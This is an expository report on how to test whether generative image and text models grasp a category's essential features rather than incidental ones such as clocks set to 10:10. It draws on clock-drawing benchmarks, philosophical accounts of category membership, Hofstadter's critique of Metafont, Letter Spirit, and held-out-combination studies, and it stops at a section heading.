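# Whether generative models capture the essential features of a category they reproduce

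## The question and the basic test

A generative model is a system trained on examples to produce new text, images, video or other data resembling them. Such a model can produce convincing pictures of clocks, poems or videos of falling objects without having separated the features that make something a clock, a poem or a fall from those that usually accompany them. Researchers can test for this separation by requesting new examples in which the accompanying features are changed and checking whether the results still belong to the category.

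The analogue clock is a convenient case, because product photographers mostly set the hands to ten past ten. *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017) dates the custom to the 1950s and reports that advertisements in the 1920s and 1930s almost always showed 8:20, which is just as symmetrical and leaves the maker's logo uncovered. In the study, 46 people rated the same twenty watches set to three different times, and found them more pleasing at 10:10 than at 8:20 or 11:30. The custom may well help to sell watches, but the 10:10 setting is not an essential feature of a watch, since one showing 8:20 is just as much a watch.

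A model that learns from such photographs can produce excellent clocks and still fail when someone asks for 4:25. The press had noticed this by January 2025, when Digital Camera World published *Why are AI-generated images of clocks always set to 10 past 10?* A year later, in *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*, the artist Brian Moore told Popular Science that he kept getting 10:10 however specific his prompts were. The most useful measurement comes from *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026), which tested 52 commercial image models on 7 October 2026 by asking for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt named no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, written in digits. All three clocks were right in 34% of the pictures, and a quarter of the dials still showed 10:10. Describing the position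 of each hand in words did not improve the results, with all three clocks right in 30% of the pictures.

These averages cover very different models. OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Flare and Sunburst drew every requested time, while MAI Image 2.5 and two versions of Flux.2 (Pro and Max) always drew the hands at ten past ten. So some image models can now draw 4:25, though many of those on sale still cannot. Flare and Sunburst already have a successor, released after Cazzaniga's test. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* dates their release to 8 September 2026 and the successor's to 4 November. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) found that four older models placed both hands within 6° of the requested position in fewer than 1% of pictures.

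Cazzaniga's figures call for some caution because AI systems read the dials. The two main readers agreed on 96% of them, but no human has yet audited a sample of the dials on which they agreed. Cazzaniga also says that the study does not test where the default comes from. Training photographs are the obvious explanation, but nobody has counted the clocks in these models' training data.

### Terms

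A *category* is a kind of thing or phenomenon, such as clocks, haiku, optical illusions or falling bodies. An *instance* is one member of a category, or one output that a model produces as a member.

An *essential feature* is one that something must have to belong to the category, under a stated account of what membership requires. The account must be stated because people disagree about what makes a feature essential. In this report, a clock must have a dial and two hands, coupled so that the hour hand moves from one numeral to the next while the minute hand goes round once. An *incidental feature* is one that many instances share but that can change without ending membership, such as the time 10:10 on a clock. *UNMASK* (2026) uses the same notion for text classifiers, describing a search for surface patterns that appear across examples but "are not logically necessary" for the task.

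A *typical feature* is one that is common among known instances, whether it is essential or incidental. Photographed clocks typically have two hands and show 10:10. Counting is enough to establish that both features are typical, but not to determine which one a clock could lose and still be a clock.

The *setting* is the context, style, material or other features in which someone requests an instance, for example a brass clock in a hotel lobby. A *new instance* is an output that is neither a copy nor a trivial variation of a training example. A *valid instance* belongs to the category by a criterion that the tester fixed before the test. An output can be valid without being new, such as an exact copy of a training photograph of a clock, or new without being valid, such as a new picture of a clock whose hour and minute hands are inconsistent. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026)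 reports validity and novelty separately, using artificial data for which the rule and the whole training set are known. Outputs began to obey the rule at one point in training and began to reproduce training examples at a later point (these points are the "clocks" of the title). Between the two points, the outputs were both valid and new.

### What training rewards

*A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (Lamb, 2021) gives the standard mathematical picture. The training examples are samples from some distribution *p(x)*, such as the distribution of clock photographs. The model defines its own distribution, *q(x)*, which depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to make *q* as similar to *p* as possible, according to some measure of difference that is zero exactly when the two are identical. The main types of model are trained to do this in different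 ways.

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives either a real photograph or one of the generator's pictures, and outputs a probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this probability accurate, and the generator to raise the probability the discriminator assigns to its pictures. If the generator produced only flawless clocks at 4:25, the discriminator could pick them out easily, since real photographs rarely show that time, and training would push the generator back towards 10:10.

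To train a diffusion model, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a real picture, and the network estimates the noise that was added. Güzelant and colleagues write the error as ‖ε − ε<sub>θ</sub>(z<sub>t</sub>, t, c)‖², where ε is the noise, z<sub>t</sub> the noisy picture, t the stage of noising, c the encoded prompt and ε<sub>θ</sub> the network's estimate. Training makes this error small on average over many pictures and many amounts of noise. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes the estimated noise over a few dozen steps. When noise completely hides the hands in a picture, the estimate with the lowest average error depends on where hands usually are.

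Most language models work through a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token given the ones before. The probability of the whole text is the product *q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …* Training raises the probability of the texts in the training set. If "ten" follows "the clock showed ten past" in 99 sentences out of 100, a model scores best by giving "ten" a probability of 0.99.

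A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It typically joins a language model to a component that encodes images, and learns from pictures paired with text. In experiments on image generators, it often serves as the judge, the person, program or model that decides whether an output is valid. Güzelant and colleagues used two such models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to read the generated dials, and added a specialised clock reader and human annotators because vision-language models are unreliable on precise geometry. On ClockBench, a test of clock reading, the best model's accuracy rose from 13.3% in September 2025 to 66.7% a year later, compared with 89.1% for humans, according to Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*.

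All these procedures reward a model for matching the training examples. A feature's effect on the score depends on how often it occurs and what it occurs with, not on whether it is essential or incidental. If every training photograph shows two clock hands and 99% show the time as 10:10, the two features affect the score in almost the same way.

They do not look completely alike, and the remaining 1% matters. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes artificial problems in which some features belong to the true rule and others are only correlated with it, and that correlation reverses from one environment to another. Simple correlation cannot distinguish the two sorts of feature, but the inconsistency across environments can. Photographs of clocks at other times are similar evidence, from which a model could learn that 10:10 is dispensable. Whether it does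 has to be tested. Güzelant and colleagues lightly fine-tuned an older image model on about 10,000 clock pictures in which 10:10 was not overrepresented. With the time written as text, the model still got fewer than 1% of clocks right. With the angles of the hands supplied as numbers, in a training scheme built around them, it got 63–78% right, depending on the reader. So varied examples were not enough by themselves, and the form of the request mattered a great deal.

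### Two hypotheses about the same clocks

An invented example shows why a model's ordinary output reveals little about whether it has captured a category's essential features. Suppose a model has trained on 1,000 captioned photographs of clocks, of which 990 show 10:10 and the other 10 show various times, none of them 4:25. The model now produces good-looking clocks. Two hypotheses about what it learned would fit this output.

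- Hypothesis A: it learned a dial with two coupled hands, and also that the hands usually stand at ten past ten.
- Hypothesis B: it learned a picture of ten past ten.

If we draw 100 samples without naming a time, hypothesis A predicts about 99 clocks at ten past ten, and hypothesis B predicts 100. Under A, the chance that all 100 show ten past ten is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so that result would favour B by a factor of only 2.7. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 300 samples without an exception. A single clock showing another time would refute B as stated, but B could be amended to say that the model learned a picture of ten past ten and also copied the ten exceptions. The amended version also predicts about 99, so counting ten-past-ten clocks cannot distinguish it from A, however many samples we draw.

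A request for 4:25 distinguishes the hypotheses much better. Under hypothesis A, the hour hand would be at 132.5° and the minute hand at 150°, measured clockwise from 12. Under hypothesis B, they would be at 305° and 60°, as they always are. A handful of pictures is enough to see the difference.

If the model draws 4:25, that is strong evidence against hypothesis B. Ten past ten would be weaker evidence for B, because the model may have learned how the hands are coupled without learning to connect them with the words of a request. Cazzaniga found cases that look like this. In six pictures from a pilot run, the requested time appeared as text on the dial while the hands stayed at 10:10. MAI Image 2.5 got none of nine pictures right from text, but got all nine right once Cazzaniga attached a drawing of the correct dials. The model could evidently put the hands elsewhere, but the drawing had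 already supplied the angles, so we learn little about whether the model could have worked them out.

Results from real models support the main point that unprompted samples are a poor guide to what a model produces on request. The figures below come from Cazzaniga's repeat of the test on a second platform.

| Model | Dials at 10:10 when the prompt named no time | Pictures with all three requested times right (digits) |
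|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5 Pro | 46 of 54 | 18 of 18 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 8 of 54 | 18 of 18 |
| Flux.3 | 53 of 54 | 0 of 18 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 2 of 54 | 0 of 18 |

On request, Seedream 5 Pro got every picture right and Ideogram 4.5 got none right. Someone who saw only the unprompted pictures would probably have guessed that Ideogram understood clocks more flexibly than Seedream.

### Why typical output is no error

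When nobody has asked for anything else, a faithful model should reproduce incidental features at about the rate at which they occur in its training data. An unrequested 10:10 is therefore not necessarily a mistake. In the invented example, a model that matched the training photographs perfectly would show 10:10 in 99% of unprompted samples, and one that spread its clocks evenly over the twelve hours would match them less well.

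Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, instead count as hallucination any attribute that the prompt did not imply, such as the tall, white, tiered shape of a cake when the prompt said only "a wedding cake". Applied strictly, this definition is too broad. A picture of a working clock has to show some time, so it would always contain a hallucination unless the prompt named the time. Their examples, cakes that may *always* come out white and doctors who are *consistently* male, are more persuasive as a criticism of limited variety. That criticism would apply to a model that turned a 60% majority in its training data into 100% of its output. Such a model would reproduce frequencies badly, but it could still handle every unusual request correctly.

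### The test in three steps

The remedy is to ask for something unusual. Lamb argued for this in 2021, using the example of a giraffe. A program that captions a photograph "a giraffe walking next to tall green grass" may have recognised every detail, or it may have recognised only the giraffe and filled in the rest from what is common. With a model that makes pictures from captions, one can request a running giraffe next to short red grass. The general test has three steps.

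1. Fix what is essential. The tester states the account of membership and the criterion of validity before seeing any output. For the clock this means a dial, two hands and the coupling between them, with a tolerance for each hand.
2. Change what is incidental. The tester requests instances in settings where the usual accompaniments are absent, for instance 4:25 in place of ten past ten. A factorial version would cross several times with several styles and materials.
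3. Check whether new outputs remain valid. The tester sets aside copies and trivial variations, has a judge apply the criterion to the rest, and works out the validity rate, which is the share of outputs in a given setting that are valid.

The tolerance in the first step can determine whether the test detects a model that ignores the coupling between the hands. Suppose a model draws 4:25 with the hour hand exactly at the 4 and the minute hand exactly at the 5. The hour hand should be 12.5° past the 4. Cazzaniga's main criterion allows the hour hand an error of 0.6 of an hour, or 18°, so this clock would pass. It would fail under the 6° limit that Güzelant and colleagues use. When Cazzaniga halved the tolerances and required both readers' positions to meet them, the share of fully correct pictures fell from 34% to 19% for times requested in digits.

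## What makes a feature essential to a category

The first step of the test depends on an account of what makes something a member of the category. Defining a clock by its dial and two coupled hands excludes digital clocks and sundials, so someone who thinks a clock is anything that tells the time would want a different test. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed four main kinds of account, and each has difficulty with some categories.

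### Four accounts of membership

The most familiar account is a definition, a list of features that every member of the category has and nothing else has. In English classrooms, a haiku is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, which anyone can check by counting. This definition fits the poems poorly. Bashō's famous haiku about a crow on a bare branch doesn't meet it because the middle line has nine sounds. Senryū, Japanese comic poems of the same length about human weaknesses, do meet it, and so does any prose sentence that can be split into lines of five, seven and five syllables. Many poets would also require a word for the season and a cut between two images. That would exclude the prose sentences, but counting syllables would no longer be enough to identify a haiku.

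On a second account, members share an underlying cause or structure that produces their visible features. Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that this liquid is not water. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), argued similarly that an animal with a tiger's appearance and a reptile's insides would not be a tiger, while a tiger that has lost a leg still is one. But in everyday usage, seawater counts as water and tea does not, even though tea contains a higher proportion of H₂O. Hybrids, such as the offspring of a lion and a tigress, are the hard cases for tigers.

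Chairs have no common chemistry or ancestry, so a third account defines them by their function. On this account, a chair is a seat with a back, for one person. The difficulty is deciding whose purpose counts. A museum chair that nobody may sit on is still a chair, presumably because its maker intended it for sitting. People may sit on a tree stump at a campsite every evening, but most would not call it a chair. Optical illusions are a related case because they are defined by their effect on the viewer.

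Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), doubted that members of a category need to have anything in common. He asked readers to look for a feature shared by all games, including board games, card games and ball games. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. He found only a network of overlapping similarities, like those among members of a family. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested this idea in *Family Resemblances* (1975). They had people list the attributes of 20 members of each of six categories, such as furniture and fruit, and found that the members sharing the most attributes with the others were also the ones people rated most typical. This finding became a main support for prototype theory, which holds that people judge membership by similarity to a typical case.

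The members of a category need not all share a feature. Suppose we list six features of games and count anything with at least three as a game. One game could have the first three and another the last three, and the two would share nothing on the list. The weakness of this account is that everything resembles everything else in some way (a war resembles chess), so what counts as a game depends entirely on which features, weights and threshold we choose. Differences in typicality also don't show that membership comes in degrees. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found that people rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although both are equally odd.

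### How the account changes the test

| Account | Example | What the tester holds fixed | What the tester may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Haiku | Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Subject, mood, vocabulary |
| Underlying cause or structure | Tiger | Descent from tigers | Stripes, colour, number of legs |
| Function | Chair | A seat for one person, with a back | Legs, material, style |
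| Resemblance | Game | A total score above some threshold | A few features at a time |

The same output can therefore pass one test and fail another. Suppose someone asks for a chair with no legs, and the model draws a seat with a back, hanging from the ceiling on ropes. Judged by function, this is a chair. A judge who scores resemblance to ordinary chairs might reject it, and a judge whose definition requires four legs would have to reject it.

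If members of a category are linked by resemblance and no single feature is essential, a tester also cannot hold one feature fixed and vary all the rest at once. Removing just the players, just the rules or just the winner from a game may still leave a game, but removing all three probably does not. If a model fails to produce a game without any of them, the request may have been impossible.

Underlying causes are hard to use as a test for a different reason, at least with pictures. A picture of a tiger has no ancestry, so a judge can only look at the stripes, build and face, which this account treats as symptoms. Someone who asks an image model for a tiger without stripes will in practice have to judge the result by resemblance, or add something to the scene that establishes what the animal is.

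### Which features people treat as decisive

People often do the judging, so the features they rely on matter. In the usual experiment, people sort or compare objects chosen by the experimenter, who therefore also determines which features can matter. Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022), in *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, had people make the objects themselves. They designed eight unfamiliar outlines, each with a main body and up to five parts, such as a spike or a twirl, and tried to avoid any likeness to real things. Seventeen people saw one outline at a time on a tablet and were asked to draw new objects from the same category without copying it. Each person drew 12 variations of each outline, for a total of 1,632 drawings. Programs that generate new handwritten characters from a single example perform much the same task.

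The variations were distinguishable from attempts at exact copying. Fifteen other people copied the outlines as accurately as they could, and when a further group saw a copy beside a variation, they picked out the copy 95% of the time. People could also usually match a variation to its original. Fifteen people who sorted 320 variations under the eight outlines got 86% right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was still 79% for the quarter of the drawings that least resembled their originals.

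The drawers almost always drew straight-sided variations of straight-sided outlines and curved variations of curved ones, with a correlation of 0.99 between outline and drawing. They also kept many of an outline's parts but changed their size, direction or length. When another group matched parts between shapes, they matched 71% of an outline's area to parts of its own variations, but only 18% to parts of another outline's variations.

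Ten more people then painted the most distinctive areas of the shapes. They largely agreed on where to paint, even though "distinctive" is a vague instruction. On average, the parts of the outline with a high combined score made up 19% of the perimeter, compared with less than 1% when the researchers placed the same amounts of paint at random.

To test whether these parts decided the category, Tiedemann and colleagues replaced the most distinctive part of a drawing with the most distinctive part of another category's outline. For comparison, they swapped equally long stretches from the least distinctive regions. A new group of 15 people then sorted the altered shapes. Their accuracy was 86% for the unaltered drawings, 69% when the swapped part was indistinctive, and 32% when it was distinctive. A small part of the contour evidently had a large effect on which category people chose.

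The fall to 32% combines the effects of two changes, because each altered shape lost its own distinctive part and gained one from a rival category. Removing the spike without adding another distinctive part would separate them. The researchers also acknowledge that they added the spikes and twirls themselves, and natural objects may have fewer such obvious marks. A more basic limit on what "essential" could mean for these shapes is that nobody had defined the eight categories, so membership depended only on what people agreed on. With water or tigers, on the second account, everyone could agree on the decisive feature and be wrong.

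This difference also appears in real classes. In *Identifying features for superordinate object classification through creative drawings*, a conference poster, Schmidt, A-Izzeddin and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment with broad classes such as "animal", "tool" and "vehicle". Sixteen people drew new, unfamiliar members of nine classes and of a general class of "objects". Another 16 assigned the drawings to the nine classes or suggested a different class. They were right 69% of the time for the new drawings and 89% for drawings of familiar things, compared with about 10% for guessing. The new drawings scored 4.9 out of 10 for typicality and the familiar ones 8.2, so people could recognise many members that they found rather untypical.

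A further 35 people marked and named the parts that defined each drawing's class. For animals, the common answers included "leg" and "eye". These are good clues that something is an animal, but a sponge is an animal and has neither. People give a strange animal legs and eyes to make it recognisable, just as photographers set a watch to ten past ten to make it attractive. So human judges may well reward a model for including typical features that membership does not require, unless the tester gives them a criterion.

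### Knuth's adjustable letters and Hofstadter's objection

Letters are useful for comparing these accounts because every reader can recognise an A but few can define one. In *The Concept of a Meta-Font* (1982), the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed that instead of drawing isolated alphabets, designers should write precise instructions for drawing each letter, including how its shape varies with certain parameters. One specification would yield an endless variety of related letters. Knuth demonstrated his program, Metafont, by setting Psalm 23 with 28 parameters that changed slightly from each character to the next. The psalm begins in an old-fashioned typeface with serifs (small strokes at the ends of letters) and finishes in a modern one without them.

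The journal *Visible Language* solicited responses from prominent designers, and 16 appeared later that year (Littlejohn, *A Profession Provoked*), alongside a long reply by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (Hofstadter, 1982) focused on one sentence, in which Knuth asked whether anybody really needs a font a quarter of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica. To Hofstadter, this suggested that a program could blend any two typefaces on demand, and he saw behind it the idea that a machine with a finite number of "knobs" could produce every A. He doubted that Knuth believed this, so he was criticizing a tempting idea more than Knuth's actual position.

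1. A program that can blend any two typefaces needs a single set of parameters that covers all typefaces.
2. To capture the letter A, the program must produce every possible A at some setting (he calls this completeness) and nothing except As at any setting (consistency).
3. Whatever the parameters are, people can invent an A that no setting produces.
4. Therefore no fixed set of parameters captures the letter A. The same holds for chairs, waltzes and other categories of any complexity.

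The first premise is weaker than it looks. Hofstadter supports it with the analogy that if any two people have the same number of legs, then all people do. But a typeface can have more than one workable description, and different pairs of typefaces might share different ones. Similarly, three people can each speak two languages so that every pair shares a language without all three sharing one. The main argument survives this objection, since one could propose a universal set of parameters without reasoning from pairs.

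The third premise is the one that matters, and Hofstadter has good evidence for it. Metafont's parameters stand for measurements such as the width of a serif or the height of a crossbar. He reproduces 56 capital As from a catalogue of typefaces, and some have no crossbar while others have two or three. The A in a typeface called Stop seems to be neither closed at the top nor open at the bottom, though people who insist that every A has the same shape often cite those two features. Another typeface, Shatter, is a broken-up variation on Helvetica Medium Italic, and no one parametrising Helvetica would have thought to include a setting for it. One can add a Shatter parameter afterwards, but people will keep inventing new variations.

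The typeset Psalm 23 is not a counterexample to this. All 28 parameters came from an attempt to describe one typeface, Monotype Modern, and the typefaces at both ends of the psalm are variations on it. The sans-serif typeface at the end is just what those parameters happened to produce. Producing a typeface chosen in advance, such as Helvetica, would be much harder, and producing one that did not yet exist would be harder still.

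### Whether the comparison with logic carries the conclusion

This shows only that particular sets of parameters have failed. To argue that every possible set fails, Hofstadter compares categories with the truths of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some truth unproved. His proof constructs a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would prove something false about itself. Since the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Adding G as an axiom gives a stronger system, but that system has an unprovable truth of its own.

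Logicians call a set with this property productive. Let W<sub>e</sub> be the set of things that program number e lists. A set P is productive if there is a computable function f such that, whenever W<sub>e</sub> contains only members of P, f(e) is a member of P that is missing from W<sub>e</sub>. For arithmetic, the program lists the theorems of a formal system and f returns that system's sentence G.

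Hofstadter claims that categories such as the letter A are productive in this sense, though he says openly that this is a metaphor and not something he can prove. The metaphor is suggestive, but it lacks the function f, which Gödel supplied and which gives his theorem its force. For letters, the equivalent would be a procedure that takes any letter-drawing program and produces an A that the program cannot draw. Hofstadter can point only to type designers, who have drawn such an A for every program so far. Perhaps they always will, but their record against Metafont does not establish that.

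The number of possible pictures also poses a difficulty. A grid of m by n pixels, each black or white, allows 2<sup>mn</sup> pictures. That number is finite, and a program can in principle contain any finite list, so the As at a fixed resolution cannot form a productive set. Hofstadter considers a version of this point. He imagines a program that prints every pattern of pixels at every size, and grants that it would eventually print every A. He replies that it would be very hard to write a second program that keeps the As and throws out the Ks and the frogs. No doubt it would, but that doesn't show it is impossible. Even allowing pictures of unlimited size may not save the claim that the As form a productive set. If shrinking a picture to a million pixels never changed whether it was an A, then one enormous but finite table would settle every case.

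Finally, A-ness has no sharp boundary, whereas truth in arithmetic is normally taken to have one. Hofstadter replies that mathematicians also disagree about some undecidable statements, so the contrast is smaller than it seems, but I am not sure this helps him.

If there is no exact set of As, then no program can match it exactly, but this has nothing to do with incompleteness, and a program could still get every clear case right. On balance, the comparison with logic illustrates Hofstadter's conclusion but adds little to the support it gets from the typefaces.

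### Whether the objection reaches models that learn

In *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, Zender (2026) introduces a reprint of Hofstadter's article and claims that the article directly addresses essential issues in today's AI. He says that anyone who starts with a machine starts with a limited set of assumptions and a single target, and so excludes other targets that may be critical. This describes Metafont well, since Knuth built its parameters around Monotype Modern, but it is a poor description of a model trained on thousands of typefaces. Zender gives no argument for applying it to such a model.

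The word "parameter" also has two meanings here. In Metafont, a parameter is a setting that the user changes to get a different letter. In a neural network, the parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay the same from one picture to the next. The prompt and the random noise do vary, so they are the closer counterpart of Hofstadter's knobs. In a diffusion model, the noise contains one number for every number in the encoded picture. None of those numbers stands for the height of a crossbar, so an A without a crossbar poses no special problem. Hofstadter's best evidence, that fixed geometric measurements do not fit every A, therefore does not apply to these models.

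His distinction between completeness and consistency carries over much better. With that much noise to draw on, a model can produce plenty of variety. The difficulty is producing only As when someone asks for an A in an unusual style, and a validity rate measures how well the model does this.

A model's failure to produce every possible A is no evidence that it has missed what is essential to the letter. Hofstadter applies his claim to every finite entity, so it covers type designers as well as machines. A designer who would never have thought of Shatter can still know what an A is. A failure is informative when the model cannot meet a particular request that a competent person could.

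Zender also describes a rival account of what makes an A, on which each letter has an essential skeleton. In 1979 the type designer Adrian Frutiger looked for these skeletons by laying the most widely used typefaces over one another and seeing where they overlapped. This is an ingenious way to find typical features, but the skeleton is essential only if the As that Frutiger left out also have it, and several As in a collection like Hofstadter's 56 seem to lack it.

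### Roles, DAFFODIL and Letter Spirit

Hofstadter thought that programs could design letters only if they worked with what he called roles instead of measurements. "Crossbar" is one such role. A stroke fills it if its total score on a set of tests passes a threshold, even if it fails some of the tests. This applies a resemblance account to the parts of a letter. The same role can occur in several letters (e, f and t all have a crossbar). Letters also constrain one another, because each must stay distinct from the others. If the upright of a capital T extends even slightly above its crossbar, the result starts to look like a small t.

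Hofstadter and Gary McGraw set out to build a program on this basis. *Letter Spirit* (Hofstadter and McGraw, 1993) explains their aim by criticising DAFFODIL, an earlier program that Nanard and colleagues described in 1986. A person gives DAFFODIL a description of each letter as a few types of stroke, and an ornamental shape for each type. The program then replaces every stroke with the matching ornament to produce a new decorative alphabet.

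Hofstadter and McGraw deny that DAFFODIL is creative, objecting that a human designed all the ornaments and that the program makes no decisions of its own. They add that it stores each letter as a short, fixed list of strokes, with no information about how letters relate to one another. It handles style as surface decoration, and it cannot check whether a shape it has made looks like an A or suits the rest of the alphabet. DAFFODIL's letters may be both new and valid, but only because someone typed in the essential strokes beforehand, so its success is also no evidence that a program can separate essential features from incidental ones.

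Letter Spirit's task is to design the 26 lowercase letters in a consistent style, starting from a few examples. To keep attention on the concepts, its designers ruled out curves and variations in line thickness. Every letter consists of short straight segments on a grid of 21 points, three across and seven down, with 56 possible segments that are each on or off. Even with these limits, people drew about 1,500 different versions of the letter a on the grid. But removing one segment can turn a clear e into a clear z, and adding another can turn the z into an a.

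The same shape can also embody different roles. McGraw and Hofstadter, in *Letter Spirit*, point out that most Americans think of a small x as two crossing slashes, whereas English children learn to write it as two crescents that touch back to back. The results may be identical on paper, but the difference appears when someone varies the letter. For example, pulling the two halves apart makes sense for crescents but not for slashes.

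The 1993 plan included a worked example of how the program should handle a conflict between letter and style, starting with an f that has no crossbar. Leaving the crossbar off the t as well would match the style, but the t would then be just a vertical line, which the program's letter recogniser would class as an l. The program would therefore look for an idea close to "leave out", find "underdo", and draw a t with a short crossbar. A t needs a crossbar to distinguish it from an l, but the crossbar doesn't have to be its normal length.

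The program that Rehling and Hofstadter, in *Letter Spirit*, describe is somewhat simpler, with three modules in place of the planned four. It first builds up a description of the style from the example letters, recording recurring shapes, prohibitions (such as "no diagonal segments") and unusual ways of filling roles. Then it repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a letter, favouring those that do not yet have a good version.
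2. A module called the Drafter draws an attempt. It may adapt an existing letter, for instance by reflecting b to get d, or build the new one role by role, sometimes a segment at a time.
3. The Examiner identifies the letter and rates how well the attempt fits its category. The Adjudicator rates how well it fits the style.
4. The program keeps the attempt if it is the best so far for that letter, and otherwise discards it.

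Rehling and Hofstadter gave the program b, c, e, f and g from each of five human-designed alphabets and had it create the other 21 letters, with about 14 attempts at each. By their own count, all but perhaps five of the 105 letters were easy to recognise. About 30% were identical to the human designer's version, which the program had not received. They call the quality moderate and note some lapses in style, such as a tall d in an alphabet that otherwise has short uprights.

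A validity rate of about 95% is impressive, but it applies to the best of some 14 drafts. Many of the Drafter's individual attempts were poor, and some were unrecognisable. The result therefore depends heavily on the Examiner, which seems to be accurate. It correctly identified 93.5% of a large set of test letters, compared with 84.0% for people without special expertise. No outside panel rated the finished alphabets. Rehling and Hofstadter declined to make a quantitative comparison with human work because they thought it would be misleading for artistic creation. That may be reasonable for style, but it would be easy to ask a few people outside the project whether a shape is recognisable as a k.

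Letter Spirit has far richer knowledge than DAFFODIL and can reject its own failures, but part of the complaint against DAFFODIL still applies, because programmers supplied the definitions of the roles and the letters. Letter Spirit shows that an explicit account of roles, together with a capable judge, is enough to produce valid letters in new styles. A model trained only on pictures of letters would have to learn the roles, or something that does the same job, from the examples.

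## When a generated instance counts as new

Whether an output is new depends on what was in the training data. Some of Letter Spirit's letters matched the human designer's exactly, but they were not copies, because the program had never received the originals. A picture can surprise everyone who sees it and still be a copy of a training photograph they have never seen.

An output can stand in four relations to the training set.

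- A *copy* reproduces one training example.
- A *small variation* changes a training example trivially, for instance with a tighter crop or warmer light.
- A *recombination* joins features that the training examples show only separately. If the training set has brass clocks and clocks at 4:25, but no brass clock at 4:25, then a brass clock at 4:25 is a recombination.
- A *new structure* arranges parts in a way that no training example does. If every training clock has both hands on one pivot, a clock with its hands on separate pivots would have a new structure.

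Only recombinations and new structures count as new instances. Which of the two an instance is depends on what the tester lists as parts. If the parts are pixels, for example, every picture is a recombination. The complaint that a model "only recombines" therefore means little until someone specifies the parts.

### Searching for the nearest training example

The direct way to detect a copy is to compare each output with the training examples most similar to it. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models*, did this for three networks that invent handwritten characters. Two were fairly generic networks trained on sequences of pen movements. The third was a hybrid that draws one stroke at a time on a canvas and chooses each stroke based on the picture so far. For each invented character, they retrieved the five closest of the 19,280 training drawings.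 They judged that 7 out of 9 characters from the generic networks closely mimicked a training example, compared with 3 out of 9 from the hybrid. They call this comparison subjective, and nine characters is a very small sample.

The result also depends on how one measures similarity. Pixel by pixel, a copy shifted slightly to the left can look quite different from the original. Feinman and Lake avoided this problem by comparing features from a network that classifies characters. But that network was trained to treat all drawings of the same character alike, so a new drawing of a familiar character may score as close as a copy would. A large distance doesn't prove success, because random noise is also far from every training example. The search also requires the training set, which most companies that sell image models do not publish.

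### Holding combinations back

Researchers who train their own models can decide in advance what will count as new. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) built training sets the way psychologists build experiments, controlling a few features and letting the rest vary at random. They tested generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from them, then makes new pictures from new numbers.

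Both types of model varied even features that the training set held constant. When every training picture contained six dots, the models generated pictures with four to nine. When every training circle was either 30% or 40% red, the models most often generated circles that were 35% red, which had never occurred in training. People do something similar, and may accept the average of a set of examples more readily than the examples they actually saw. If the category is "pictures of six dots", a picture of eight dots is new but does not belong to the category.

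To test combinations of features, Zhao and colleagues used circles with five sizes, nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and five proportions of red, which gave 2,025 combinations. They trained models on 10 to 400 of these. They also used pictures of three handwritten digits, with 10 to 160 of the 1,000 possible numbers in the training set. With 10 to 20 combinations in training, the models repeated them almost exactly. With around 80 to 100, they produced nearly all the trained combinations and many that the researchers had held back. Halving or doubling the number of pictures made no difference, and neither did enlarging the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters.

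In a third experiment, the model came closer to producing every possible combination. Each picture showed two solid objects. In the small version, the training pictures had four pairs of shapes and four pairs of colours, and a torus beside a cone always appeared in blue and red. The model kept those colours in 19 of the 24 pictures it generated of that pair. In the large version, with nine pairs of each, a cone beside a cylinder appeared in only two of the colour pairs in training. The model used all nine, and 26 of its 37 pictures of those shapes had colours that they had never had in training.

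Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the number of combinations, which is plausible given the other experiments. But only the large training set contained direct evidence that the colours of the restricted pair of shapes could vary, because its cone and cylinder appeared in two pairs of colours, while the torus and cone in the smaller set appeared in only one.

The researchers warn that producing new combinations can also be a mistake, and give the example that swans are not black. But some Australian swans are black, so the example also shows how hard it is to tell which combinations are mistakes. A combination may be missing from a training set because it is impossible or because nobody photographed it.

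These models are now eight years old and tiny by current standards, so the threshold of about 80 combinations should not be applied to today's image generators. Researchers still use the method to test video models on physical conditions held out of training. Its main limitation is that the tester must control the training data and choose the features beforehand, and it detects only new combinations of those features.

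### Comparing frequencies

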